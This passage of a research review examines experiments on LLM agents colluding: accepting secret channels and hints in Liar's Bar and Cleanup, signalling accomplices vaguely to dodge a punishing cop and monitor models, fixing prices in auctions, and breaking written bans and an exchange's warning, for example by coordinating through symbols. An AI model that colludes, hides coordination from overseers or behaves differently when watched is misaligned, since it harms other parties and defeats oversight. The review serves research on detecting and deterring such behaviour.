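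Qwen2.5-72B never accepted either harmless tool, the summaries or the advice, but it accepted 58% of neutral channel offers and 90% of neutral hint offers. Claude never accepted the summaries and accepted the advice 37% of the time, but it accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz take this as evidence that the models do not accept offers by default. The evidence is good for these two models, although with 100 offers each, the difference between Claude's 37% and 49% could be due to chance.

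The control is much less informative about the other six models, which accepted 100% of both the harmless and the collusive tools, as they would if they complied by default. Their refusals when the offer listed ethical concerns are better evidence that they do not accept everything.

It is also unclear whether an agent wants the channel because it is secret or because talking to a partner is useful in itself. Nakamura and colleagues gave their agents a secret channel without asking whether they wanted it, and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Offering a public channel would resolve this ambiguity, but the harmless tools do not, because neither lets players talk.

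### What agents write about their choice

Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations from Claude, all for refusals, and 40 from GPT-4.1, all for acceptances. An unfair advantage came up in 87.5% of Claude's explanations and 90% of GPT-4.1's. Claude always appealed to fairness or the integrity of the game, and in 11 explanations it wrote that it would rather lose than accept. GPT-4.1 always cited winning or survival, and in a quarter of its explanations it added that other players might receive the same offer later.

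The researchers conclude that the models recognise the same harm but weigh it differently. The explanations are consistent with that, but the offer already contained the word "unfair", so an agent could repeat it without considering anyone's interests. In the examples, the agents also state their decision first, so the explanations justify an answer already given. Some of the text patterns used to count themes are also loose, with phrases such as "I prefer" and "I believe" enough to count as an appeal to personal principles, a theme found in 90% of Claude's explanations.

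### Newer models and observation

Zeng and Rudzicz also made offers to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 under three observation conditions, using several paraphrases. Acceptance was no longer always close to 0% or 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the openly unfair hint 68% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points across prompt variants. With 20 offers per variant, as for the larger models in the main experiment, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Some of the variation may therefore be noise, but testing a single wording could still give a misleading estimate of how often the model accepts.

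The researchers warn that a model that refuses under one observation condition may accept under another. Tests that mention oversight could therefore miss agents that accept when they see no sign of it. Refusing only when watched would suggest that a player does not consider the tool legitimate, because it would otherwise have little reason to treat the two conditions differently. Agents may also later deny a recorded acceptance, which is a separate problem for detection.

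### Obedience, legal play or willingness to cheat

Accepting the designer's standard offer breaks no stated rule, so the resulting alliance is not forbidden. Accepting also fits the game prompt's instruction that agents maximise their survival and points.

Obedience to the designer explains only part of the result. Most models accepted about as often when the offer did not mention the designer, so they did not need an authority's approval. But that version of the offer still described the tool as part of a "tool pool", and an agent could reasonably assume that the game allows any tool it provides.

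Zeng and Rudzicz give three reasons for treating refusal as the right answer:

- The tool gives two players an advantage over others who have not agreed to it and cannot detect it.
- Outside the laboratory, such tools are more likely to come from third parties than from the person the agent works for.
- An agent that accepts an openly unfair offer in a game gives little assurance that it would refuse one when real people stood to lose.

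The point about consent is persuasive, because the victims in Liar's Bar do not know that the channel exists. Diplomacy players also make secret alliances against people who have not agreed to them, but everyone at the board knows that private talks are possible and can guard against them. An earlier version of the paper went further and called the joint use of the hint a departure from "the announced rules of play", although the rules in the prompt do not ban private advice or messages. The later version bases its case on the unequal advantage "rather than any violation of the game's mechanics".

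The concern about third parties is sound, but no wording identifies an outsider as the source of the tool. The argument about real stakes depends on how well behaviour in a game predicts behaviour elsewhere. LieCraft's results suggest it may not predict it well, since changing the story from a fantasy quest to a hospital made one model more cooperative and another much less cooperative.

A further experiment comes closer to testing willingness to cheat. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the channel ten times in one conversation, with stronger moral arguments against using it each time, and ran this 20 times per model. GPT-4.1's adoption rate fell from 100% to 40%. Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer, including one that called using the tool "equivalent to cheating". Accepting that offer is hard to describe as innocent use of a game feature. However, both models may have been staying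 consistent with their earlier acceptances, since they refused when a first offer listed ethical concerns.

Claude, by contrast, was told in the later offers that no one would be harmed, that the designer had included the tool in the game on purpose, and that using it was not cheating. Claude refused all ten offers in every run, so its refusals evidently did not depend on believing that a rule prohibited the tool.

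These experiments are therefore good evidence that many models will take an advantage described as unfair in the offer, but little evidence about whether the same models would break a rule. Even the version with a threat of disqualification does not settle this, because most larger models also refused when the offer listed only the ethical concerns. A direct test would add one sentence banning private communication to the game's rules, keep the neutral offer, and have another player make it.

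### Inviting an accomplice when someone may punish

In the Liar's Bar test, the researchers wrote the invitations, and the initiator risked nothing by choosing the wrong partner. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must communicate with a possible accomplice in front of someone who may object.

Their main game has four roles. A proposer and an accomplice start with 40 points each, and a passive victim has 150. The proposer sends the accomplice a public message, and then each privately chooses to take or pass. Taking costs 10 points. If both take, they split 100 of the victim's points, so each finishes with 80. A player who takes alone finishes with 30. The fourth player, the "cop", reads the message but does not see the moves, and can deduct up to 35 points from the proposer.

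The payoffs explain why a hint can be worth more than an open proposal. Let p be the probability that the accomplice takes, and d the deduction. The proposer expects 30 + 50p − d from proposing and taking, compared with 40 from staying out of trouble and passing. Taking therefore pays only if

p > (10 + d) / 50

With no deduction, the proposer gains on average from taking if the accomplice is more than 20% likely to take too. The full deduction raises that threshold to 90%. The accomplice faces no punishment, so it gains on average from taking whenever it thinks the proposer is more than 20% likely to take.

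In one version, proposers chose among three fixed messages: an open proposal to take, an open proposal to pass, and a vague remark. Without a cop, all three main models almost always openly proposed taking. With a cop, Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted most towards the vague remark, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.1 shifted partly to the vague remark but more to proposing a pass.

The vague remark worked almost as well on accomplices as an open proposal. The table shows how often accomplices took when a cop was present, with 50 trials for each figure.

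| What the accomplice received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open proposal to take | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Vague remark | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Open proposal to pass | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| No message, and no mention of one | 46% | 56% | 40% |
| News that a message had been lost | 40% | 10% | 42% |

The gap between the vague remark and no message shows that the remark itself helped the players coordinate. The payoffs alone were not enough, and neither was knowing that the proposer had tried to communicate. Claude chose to take after only 36% of vague remarks when there was no cop, compared with 98% when there was one. Perhaps with a cop present, the accomplice could see why the proposer might avoid speaking plainly.

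Cops deducted less for vague remarks than for open proposals, even though they identified the vague remarks as attempts to collude in 81% to 99% of their explanations. When they held back, they said it was because the proposer could deny trying to collude. Kaushik and colleagues report that people behaved similarly in an earlier version of the game, where proposers became less direct, accomplices understood them and punishers showed some leniency.

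Models were worse at writing a suitable hint than at selecting one. An LLM judge rated their messages from 1 to 7 for directness, with 4 meaning an indirect suggestion to take. When the models wrote their own messages with a cop present, Claude produced nine messages rated 4 or below in 50 trials while intending to take. GPT-5.1 produced one and Gemini none.

Over 50 rounds with feedback, the messages became less direct, and Claude and Gemini earned more. GPT-5.1 gained little because accomplices became less willing to join as its messages became vaguer. The instructions told proposers to find wording that drew a low deduction and still recruited the accomplice, so this part of the experiment measures skill at an assigned task. Taking was also a legal move throughout. The cop could reduce the gain from a pact but not forbid it, and even after the maximum deduction a successful proposer kept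 45 points, compared with 40 for passing.

### Finding an unknown partner

In a second game, two agents with a hidden role join a simulated workplace chat of three, five or seven agents, this time without knowing who shares the role or whether anyone does. The other agents have instructions to do their work and flag suspicious behaviour. Within 15 rounds, each hidden agent may privately name one suspected partner, and the pair succeeds if they name each other.

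| Agents in the chat | Random guessing | Gemini, no guidance | Gemini, guided | Claude, guided | GPT-5.1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 70.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 83.3% | 13.3% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 36.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% |

Without guidance on how to signal, Claude and GPT-5.1 never succeeded at any group size. These failures should not be counted as refusals, because the agents' private notes suggest that Claude often avoided signalling for fear of detection, while GPT-5.1 tended to wait for its partner to move first. With guidance, Claude matched or beat Gemini in the larger groups. GPT-5.1's results in those groups were not clearly better than guessing, since each figure rests on 30 trials.

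No ordinary agent flagged a hidden agent in any trial. Kaushik and colleagues also had separate monitor models score how suspicious the public messages were. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary agents, the standard monitors caught 17% to 45% of Gemini's successful pairs in the version without guidance.

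## What allied agents say and do once a pact is active

Accepting a secret tool does not harm the other players until the partners use it, so Zeng and Rudzicz let play continue after alliances formed in two games, Liar's Bar and Cleanup. They compared each player's behaviour and score before and after a tool became active. The players were four small models named Mike (Mistral-7B), Luke (LLaMA-3-8B), Lily (LLaMA-3.1-8B) and Quinn (Qwen2.5-7B).

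### Why a promise not to challenge is worth points

In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match the round's target card (King, Queen or Ace), and only the next player may challenge. Every player starts the round with two target cards, two other cards and a Joker, which counts as a target card. The player who laid the cards loses the challenge if any of them fails to match, and otherwise the challenger loses.

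The loser fires a six-chamber revolver at themselves. It holds one bullet and advances one chamber with each pull, so a player who has survived the earlier pulls has a 1/(7 − k) chance of dying on pull k. That chance is 1/6 on the first pull, 1/5 on the second and 1 on the sixth. A challenge ends the round, survivors get new hands, and play continues until one player is left.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
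| Catching a bluff | +2 |
| Letting an honest play pass | +2 |
| Emptying one's hand unchallenged | +2 |
| Surviving a round in which another player dies | +1 |
| Challenging an honest play and surviving | −1 |
| Dying | −2 |
| Finishing as last or second-last survivor | +3 or +2 |

In an invented round, the target is King, and Mike holds two Kings, a Joker, a Queen and an Ace. He lays the Queen and the Ace and claims they are two Kings. If Luke, who plays next, challenges, he earns 2 points and Mike has to pull the trigger. If they have a pact, Luke lets the bluff pass. Suppose nobody challenges the next few plays either, and Mike then lays his two Kings and the Joker. Luke passes again and earns 2 points because this play is honest, while Mike earns 2 for emptying his hand.

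| From Mike's two plays | Luke challenges the bluff | Luke keeps the pact |
|---|---|---|
| Mike's trigger pulls | 1 | 0 |
| Mike's expected points (first pull) | −0.33 | +2 |
| Luke's expected points | +2.17 | +2 |
| Pair's total | +1.83 | +4 |

The pact helps the pair as a whole but not Luke. He can expect to benefit only when Mike decides whether to challenge him. Because the turn order is fixed, that happens only after Lily and Quinn are out. If the partners sat opposite each other, neither could protect the other at the start of a round. The agents did not know the seating when they chose their partners.

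### Fewer challenges and higher scores

The tool became active at game 20 of each 50-game run, and the researchers repeated each condition with three random seeds. Mike and Luke were the allies under both tools. The scores are averages per player per game.

| Measure | Channel: before | Channel: after | Hint: before | Hint: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies' challenge rate | 97.6% | 30.7% | 85.0% | 49.5% |
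| Allies' bluff rate | 43.9% | 51.4% | 43.2% | 48.0% |
| Allies' score | 10.33 | 31.80 | 11.88 | 21.89 |
| Lily and Quinn's score | 2.99 | 3.06 | 2.36 | 3.08 |

In runs without a tool, these measures hardly changed at game 20. The allies mainly stopped challenging. They bluffed only a little more often, and under the hint the increase could easily be due to chance.

The challenge rate combines decisions about a partner's plays with decisions about everyone else's, so it doesn't show how faithfully Mike and Luke kept their promise. If they never challenged each other and still challenged outsiders 97.6% of the time, about 69% of their decisions must have concerned a partner's play. That could have happened, because two partners who outlast the others face only each other. They may also have challenged Lily and Quinn less often. The hint tells agents never to challenge their partner but also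 to challenge everybody else more aggressively, which helps explain why the rate drops less under the hint.

Some of the allies' gain may have little to do with coordination. Before the tool, they challenged almost everything, in a game that pays 2 points for letting an honest play pass. Let b be the chance that a play is a bluff. Counting only immediate points, with neither player having pulled the trigger yet, the expected values are:

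- Challenge: 2b + b/6 − (1 − b)(5/6 + 2/6) = 3.33b − 1.17
- Pass: 2(1 − b)

Passing is better than challenging whenever the probability that a play is a bluff is below about 59%. Mike and Luke bluffed 44% to 51% of the time, so each could have gained by letting the other's plays pass even if they had never exchanged a message. Passing also keeps the round going, which gives them more chances to score. Researchers could separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of challenging less by advising one agent to challenge less without giving it a partner.

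There is only weak evidence that the victims lost points. The definition of weak collusion requires every victim to end up worse off than in the baseline, but Lily and Quinn's average did not fall after the tool became active. Zeng and Rudzicz compare the victims' average of 3.06 points with the channel to their average of 3.89 over the same games in runs without a tool. But a similar gap (2.99 against 3.90) already existed in the first 19 games, before anyone had a channel.

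Lily and Quinn fell further behind, which matters because the player with the highest total wins overall. But Mike and Luke already averaged more than twice Lily and Quinn's score when no tool was available.

### The partners' messages

Zeng and Rudzicz searched 1,869 secret messages from 31 games for fixed word patterns. One of the three runs has exactly 31 games from game 20 onwards, so the messages probably come from that run. A message can fall into several categories.

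| Content | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Suggests a strategy | 93.3% |
| Affirms the alliance | 90.2% |
| Shares the sender's hand | 79.6% |
| Promises not to challenge | 73.7% |
| Names a player to eliminate | 73.6% |
| Mentions secrecy | 45.3% |
| Discusses a bluff | 12.3% |

The partners used the channel to cooperate. Mike assured Luke that he would not challenge any of Luke's plays "no matter what happens", and later wrote that he was ready to sacrifice himself for the alliance. They rarely talked explicitly about bluffing, which fits the small change in the bluff rate.

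Much of what the allied agents wrote was muddled. Luke once reported holding "3 Aces, 1 Queen, 1 Joker", which is impossible if the game dealt hands as described, since no player gets more than two cards of one rank. Either he misread his hand or he misled his partner. In another message, Luke proposed that he and Mike "take down Lily and Luke", and Mike once told Luke to watch for chances to "take out Mike". The search for targets accepts all four names, so it would count a player naming itself as a plan to eliminate an opponent. Zeng and Rudzicz caution that the counts measure wording, not the exact prevalence of each behaviour.

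It is also uncertain how much of the pact the agents devised. They clearly didn't devise it under the hint, which repeats its instructions every round. Zeng and Rudzicz accept that play under the hint measures what the tool does when it works as offered. They view the channel differently and say that no prompt asked for the promises not to challenge.

The invitations cast doubt on whether the agents devised these arrangements themselves. To share the hint, a partner must agree never to challenge the initiator, and the channel's invitation follows the same template, with the tool's name and benefits changed. If the channel's invitation kept that commitment, one partner had accepted the central term of the pact before the first message. Luke's phrase "As per our alliance rules" would be consistent with this. The prompt for each message also displays the agent's private hand just above the space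 for writing, which is close to an invitation to share it. Still, the channel is better evidence that agents make their own arrangements than the hint is, because agents using the channel had to choose their targets and plan each round themselves. An invitation that offered only private messages would make the evidence much clearer.

### Freezing rivals in Cleanup

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used the game Cleanup to study agents that learn by trial and error in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Players collect apples from a field, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans up the waste. Zeng and Rudzicz made a text version of the game, played on a grid of five rows and six columns with a river down the middle.

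An agent earns a point for each apple it steps on. Pollution builds up in the river, and no new apples appear once it reaches 6 units. Cleaning removes 5 units. An agent can also "zap" a rival on an adjacent tile, freezing the rival for five steps. Neither cleaning nor zapping earns points directly. Partners can gain by never zapping each other, by both zapping the same rival, or by leaving the cleaning to others.

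Each run had 20 games. Mike and Lily got the channel at game 5, and Mike and Quinn got the hint at game 10. Their average scores changed as follows:

| Tool | Allies: before | Allies: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Hint | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The victims' scores fell sharply, while the same players' scores rose slightly over the same games in runs without a tool. With the channel, cleaning fell from 31.2% of the victims' actions to 0.6%, and zapping fell from 25.8% to 1.6%, as expected of players who spend most of the game frozen.

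The allies gained little or nothing. Their average score rose with the hint and fell with the channel, but neither change is statistically significant. Zeng and Rudzicz therefore use cumulative scores to argue that every colluder gains, which is the second condition of weak collusion. They describe these scores as higher than in the runs without a tool. The averages support this for the hint, where they work out to about 130 points per ally over 20 games, compared with 114 without the tool, although nearly 5 of the extra 16 points came before the hint arrived. For the channel, they work out to about 121 points with or without it, and the allies did slightly worse than the baseline once the channel was open.

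After the channel opened, the four players' combined harvest fell from about 25 apples a game to 12. One likely reason is that the allies, Mike and Lily, froze the players who were cleaning the river. Before the channel opened, Luke and Quinn spent ten times as large a share of their actions on cleaning as the allies did. The allies replaced little of that lost cleaning, raising their own share from 3.1% to 3.9%.

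The allies also missed apples because they played poorly. In one game, they stood beside apples for several steps without taking them, then zapped the rivals who came near. A more capable pair would probably have let the rivals clean and zapped them only when they went for an apple.

The allies zapped in 64.6% of their actions both before and after the channel opened, so they did not freeze their rivals by zapping more often. Sparing each other would have left more zaps for their rivals, but the software may also have made those zaps more effective. An earlier version of the paper describes a rule under which an ally's zap always hit some non-ally in the chosen direction, while an ordinary zap needed an adjacent target. That version called the rule the "reliability layer" that turned the allies' intent into results. The current version states that zaps work identically with and without the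 tools. If the guaranteed hits were active in the reported games, they, rather than the pact, would account for much of the collapse. A log of which zaps hit, and from how far away, would show whether they were.

### Equality of rewards

To compare the two games, Zeng and Rudzicz borrowed a measure of equality from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*:

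E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Wᵢ − Wⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Wᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is player i's total score and n is the number of players. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. E is 1 if everyone has the same total. With four players, E is 0.5 if two of them split the whole score equally and 0.25 if one player has all of it.

In Cleanup with the channel, the averages imply totals of about 121 for each ally and 27 for each victim. Each of the four ally–victim pairs differs by 94, and the double sum counts every pair twice, which gives 752. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 296, or 2,368, so E is 1 − 752/2,368, or about 0.68. The published figure is slightly lower, which would happen if the two allies' totals also differed.

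| Game | No tool | Hint | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |

Zeng and Rudzicz point out that the channel produced the most inequality in both games. In Cleanup, however, the channel was active for five more games than the hint, because it opened at game 5 and the hint arrived at game 10. If equality (E) were calculated from only the average scores after activation, it would be roughly 0.55 with the channel and 0.51 with the hint, so inequality would be greater with the hint.

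The equality measure falls whether the allies score more or the victims score less, so it does not show the main difference between the games. Perolat and colleagues proposed it alongside three other measures, including efficiency, which is based on all players' combined rewards. With the channel, the four players' combined score rose from about 27 to 70 points a game in Liar's Bar but halved in Cleanup.

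Unequal rewards are not evidence of a pact, because a single agent can cause the inequality. In one of Perolat's experiments, only one of twelve agents could temporarily remove others from an apple-gathering game. It took over a territory and collected more apples than the rest without a partner.

### Would stronger models do more harm?

When a pact was active in Liar's Bar, the allies' scores rose threefold while the victims' scores stayed flat. In Cleanup, the victims lost nearly all of their score, but the allies gained little. Neither game clearly shows both a gain for the allies and a loss for the victims. A test of weak collusion would need both changes in the same game, measured against a baseline from before the pact, when the two groups' scores matched.

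The results also come from only four players, all models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mike belonged to every alliance, so Mike's behavior may explain part of the pattern. Each condition had only three seeds, and games within a run share a history, so Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory. They tested whether larger models would accept the tools, but leave the study of how those models play to later work.

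Stronger partners would probably report their hands correctly and keep the river clean, which could produce the gains missing in Cleanup. Stronger victims might defend themselves better by noticing that one player never challenges another or by staying out of zapping range. A capable ally also has a reason to abandon the pact in Liar's Bar, where only one player can finish with the highest total. Researchers could test these possibilities separately by seating a strong pair first among weak players and then among equals.

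## Side deals in bargaining, market and mutual-review games, with and without a ban

Neither Liar's Bar nor Cleanup had a rule against the pacts that formed in them. Market games come closer to prohibiting such pacts, because price-fixing is illegal outside the game and some researchers also ban it in the agents' prompts.

### Price floors without a ban

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, describes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds. The prompt gave each agent one goal, to maximise its total profit. Agents could message any trader who accepted messages, but the prompt did not suggest what to use messages for. Sellers used them to agree on minimum asking prices and to take turns at the best trades.

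The post's headline figures are based on scores from o3, an OpenAI model that read the logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games and Grok 3 Beta did so in 19%. Eleven other models fell between them.

These scores combine two kinds of deal. Sellers who agree on a price floor are fixing prices, but o3 also gave scores of 9 and 10 to agreements between a seller and a buyer. In one of these, Claude Opus 4 asked for 40 while the buyer bid 64, and they repeated the arrangement six times. Trades cleared at the midpoint, here 52, so the wide gap cost them nothing and helped them match with each other ahead of their rivals. o3's scores for these agreements may be legally correct, since real exchanges often restrict trades arranged in advance. Still, a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are not forming a cartel, since most negotiated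 sales work this way.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message one another with ten in which they could not. In each session, five sellers offered metal that cost them $80 per lot to five buyers who valued it at $100 per lot. A session lasted 30 rounds, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Sellers who could message one another showed more intent to coordinate in their private reasoning, and their asking prices became more alike over time. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without.

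In Agrawal and colleagues' market, which has equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. They treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations, but a higher price is not in itself a sign of collusion. The sellers' messages and reasoning are better evidence of collusion than the price.

The sellers who exchanged messages also earned less in total, about $451 compared with $613 without messages, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Dividing each total by the average margin suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without. The sellers apparently held out for high prices and lost sales. They were trying to fix prices, but on these figures their joint play would not count as weak collusion, which requires every colluder to gain.

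Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler pricing game. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent had already offered in round 1 to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would divide the market as well as fix its prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

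Price-matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with identical costs and goods would also charge identical prices if they competed hard, though those prices would be much closer to cost. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

High prices alone do not prove that sellers are maintaining a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests whether other sellers respond to a price cut with cuts of their own that make undercutting unprofitable. The study trained LLM pricing agents against either a rival that copied their last price or one that cheated. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of agent earned the same profits, but only those trained against the cheater punished price cuts, and only in four of nine training runs. An agent may therefore keep its price high because it has misread its market, which a ban on agreements would not address.

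### When the ban comes only from the law

None of these prompts banned price agreements, and the games provided the channels for making them, so the agreements were not forbidden pacts as this report uses the term. *An inquiry into emergent collusion* nevertheless presents them as evidence that models "can coordinate illegally on their own".

These deals could count as breaches because the prompts described realistic markets, where price-fixing is a serious offence. Agrawal and colleagues told their sellers that they represented companies on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A company that tells its agent to maximise profit does not normally mean that the agent may commit crimes, so one could read the instruction as requiring the agent to obey the law. The models also seem to know roughly what the law prohibits. When the researchers told sellers that an overseer was watching, one planned to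 sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

On the other hand, an agent may treat a simulated auction as a game to which competition law does not apply, just as it does not apply to a person who buys up a whole neighbourhood in Monopoly. The prompt in the LessWrong auction also described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system, which an agent could take to mean that it was not responsible for legal compliance.

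The disagreement depends on whether the agents treat the scenario as a real deployment, which we can't tell from their trades. The explicit price floors would probably be illegal in a real market, but the legal claim is doubtful for agents that only match public prices, because US antitrust law generally targets agreements rather than parallel pricing. The LessWrong post suggests adding a rule to the prompt that requires agents to comply with antitrust law, but does not test one.

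A game's rules can also allow players to buy cooperation. In So Long Sucker, giving an ally chips in return for help is normal play, though the same payment between rival bidders would look like a bribe.

### A written ban in a Cournot market

*Institutional AI* tests a written ban most directly, using the prompt that forbids firms to coordinate output or divide up products. The game is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

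Two firms make two products, and each can produce up to 100 units per round. The experiment reproduces a 2024 study by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, in which one firm made product A for $40 and product B for $50, while the other had the opposite costs. If Q is the total output of a product, its price is

P = 100 − Q/2

The following table shows three ways to play the game with these numbers. In the first, the Nash equilibrium, each firm chooses the best output for itself given what the other produces.

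| How the firms play | Price of each product | Profit per firm per round | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (about 47 and 27 units) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Each makes 30 units of both products | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

Dividing the market raises each firm's profit by about $356 a round. A firm that broke the arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product would gain $200 in that round, then lose the $356 in every later round if the two went back to competing. The firms cannot exchange messages, but each sees the other's past output, so they can still divide the market and keep it divided.

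The last column gives the collusion tier from *Institutional AI*, which runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how much each firm concentrates on one product and how much one firm dominates each product, both relative to the Nash equilibrium. It therefore detects market division but not every cartel. In the table's last row, the firms restrict output and customers pay $70, just as they would in a divided market, but the tier is 0.

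The experiment compared three conditions: no ban, the written ban alone, and enforcement with fines. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of models. The table gives the average tier for all six pairings and for the three in which both firms used the same model.

| Condition | All six pairings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Grok-4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 3.10 | 2.80 | 2.93 | 3.20 |
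| Written ban | 3.02 | 2.73 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| Enforcement | 1.82 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 1.53 |

The written ban had almost no overall effect. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without it and 44% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ban seemed to reduce collusion among Grok agents and increase it among GPT-5 Mini agents, but each of those averages comes from only 15 runs, so neither result is reliable.

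These runs are nonetheless good evidence that agents broke an operator's instruction. The ban prohibits specialising in one product and leaving the other to a rival, so a firm that did this broke it whether or not the two firms had reached an understanding. It is less clear that the agents meant to disobey. In the same notice, the operator also told them to set quantities that maximised their own firm's profit, and an agent could have specialised simply because one product was cheaper for it to make.

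### What enforcement added

In the enforcement condition, a program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend it from the market for several rounds. Firms that diversified could recover their standing. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

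The design follows a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the worked example, Δπ is $356. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs $630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 56% in each round. If the fine is 100% of profit, a 20% chance is enough to deter the firm.

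The fall in collusion is large, and it occurred in all six pairings. But the program fined firms for specialisation and market concentration, which also determine the collusion tier. Every round, it also sent each firm a notice with its status and advice to "diversify across commodities". Firms could therefore have learned to improve their tier without competing harder. The program separately checked for outputs that stayed too similar. That check might have caught the cartel in the last row of the worked example, but the reported tier would not show it. Total profits fell too, though the fines account for some of that fall.

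It is also unclear how much the fines mattered compared with the notices. Unlike the written ban, which was a fixed text, the notices were specific, changed with the firm's behaviour and explained how to comply. Sending the same notices without deducting any money would separate the two effects.

### A similar ban in a pricing game

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested a much shorter instruction to avoid collusion. Two GPT-5-mini agents with a long-term profit goal set prices 57% above the competitive level. Adding the instruction to their prompt lowered prices to 29% below that level. The average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, close to the cost of the goods.

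The instruction removed high prices, but the agents did not return to ordinary competition, which would still have earned them a reasonable profit. Two GPT-5-mini agents with a short-term profit goal also priced 29% below the competitive level, without any instruction about collusion. The ban may therefore have triggered a general habit of cutting prices rather than a careful attempt to follow a rule. Each condition had only five runs.

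GPT-5 Mini was also the model that seemed to do worse under the written ban in the Cournot market. One possible reason is that a seller who wants to avoid collusion can lower its price, while a firm in the Cournot market has to make more of the product that costs it more, which looks like bad business to an agent with a profit goal.

*Position* (2026), which argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, tested prompts that cited penalties or gave Wikipedia's definition of a cartel. These prompts discouraged collusion more effectively in GPT-5.4 than in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek.

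### A warning from the exchange and pressure from the boss

Operators can also give instructions that conflict with a ban. Agrawal and colleagues told some sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone who colluded. If an LLM overseer gave the sellers' messages the highest collusion score, all sellers could send at most five characters per message for the rest of the session. Other sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to have them "decommissioned" if they did not maintain healthy profit margins. A third group received both.

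| What the sellers were told | Average trade price | Total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither message | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Exchange's warning | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Chief executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column again divides total profit by the average margin. The warning alone lowered prices and reduced signs of coordination. After losing the ability to write full sentences, some sellers still tried to coordinate by sending symbols such as "~" (perhaps to keep prices steady) or a downward arrow. Those attempts clearly broke a stated rule, unlike the price floors in sessions without a warning.

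With both messages, the average price was almost the same as under the chief executive's threat alone. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers prioritized satisfying their boss over avoiding the overseer. The prices are consistent with this, but the chief executive's message also said that management was tracking each agent's average sale price. That would give even a seller acting alone a reason to refuse low-priced trades, a possibility they acknowledge. The coordination scores also rose, which is stronger evidence that the sellers disregarded the warning.

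The experiment cannot show whether the threat or the message limit did more to lower prices. A test in which sellers faced the threat without the message limit would measure the threat's effect alone.

### Approving work that the rules say to reject

In markets, it is often hard to say what an honest agent would have done. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a game where this is much clearer. The game comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a separate study from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*.

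Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes, each with three steps:

1. Each agent checks a piece of Python code against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents exchange two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.

An agent may accept only if it has seen the other's complete log, but the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting every time. But a verdict earns 10 points if it correctly reflects whether the other agent did its task properly. The other agent usually has, so accepting normally earns more points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

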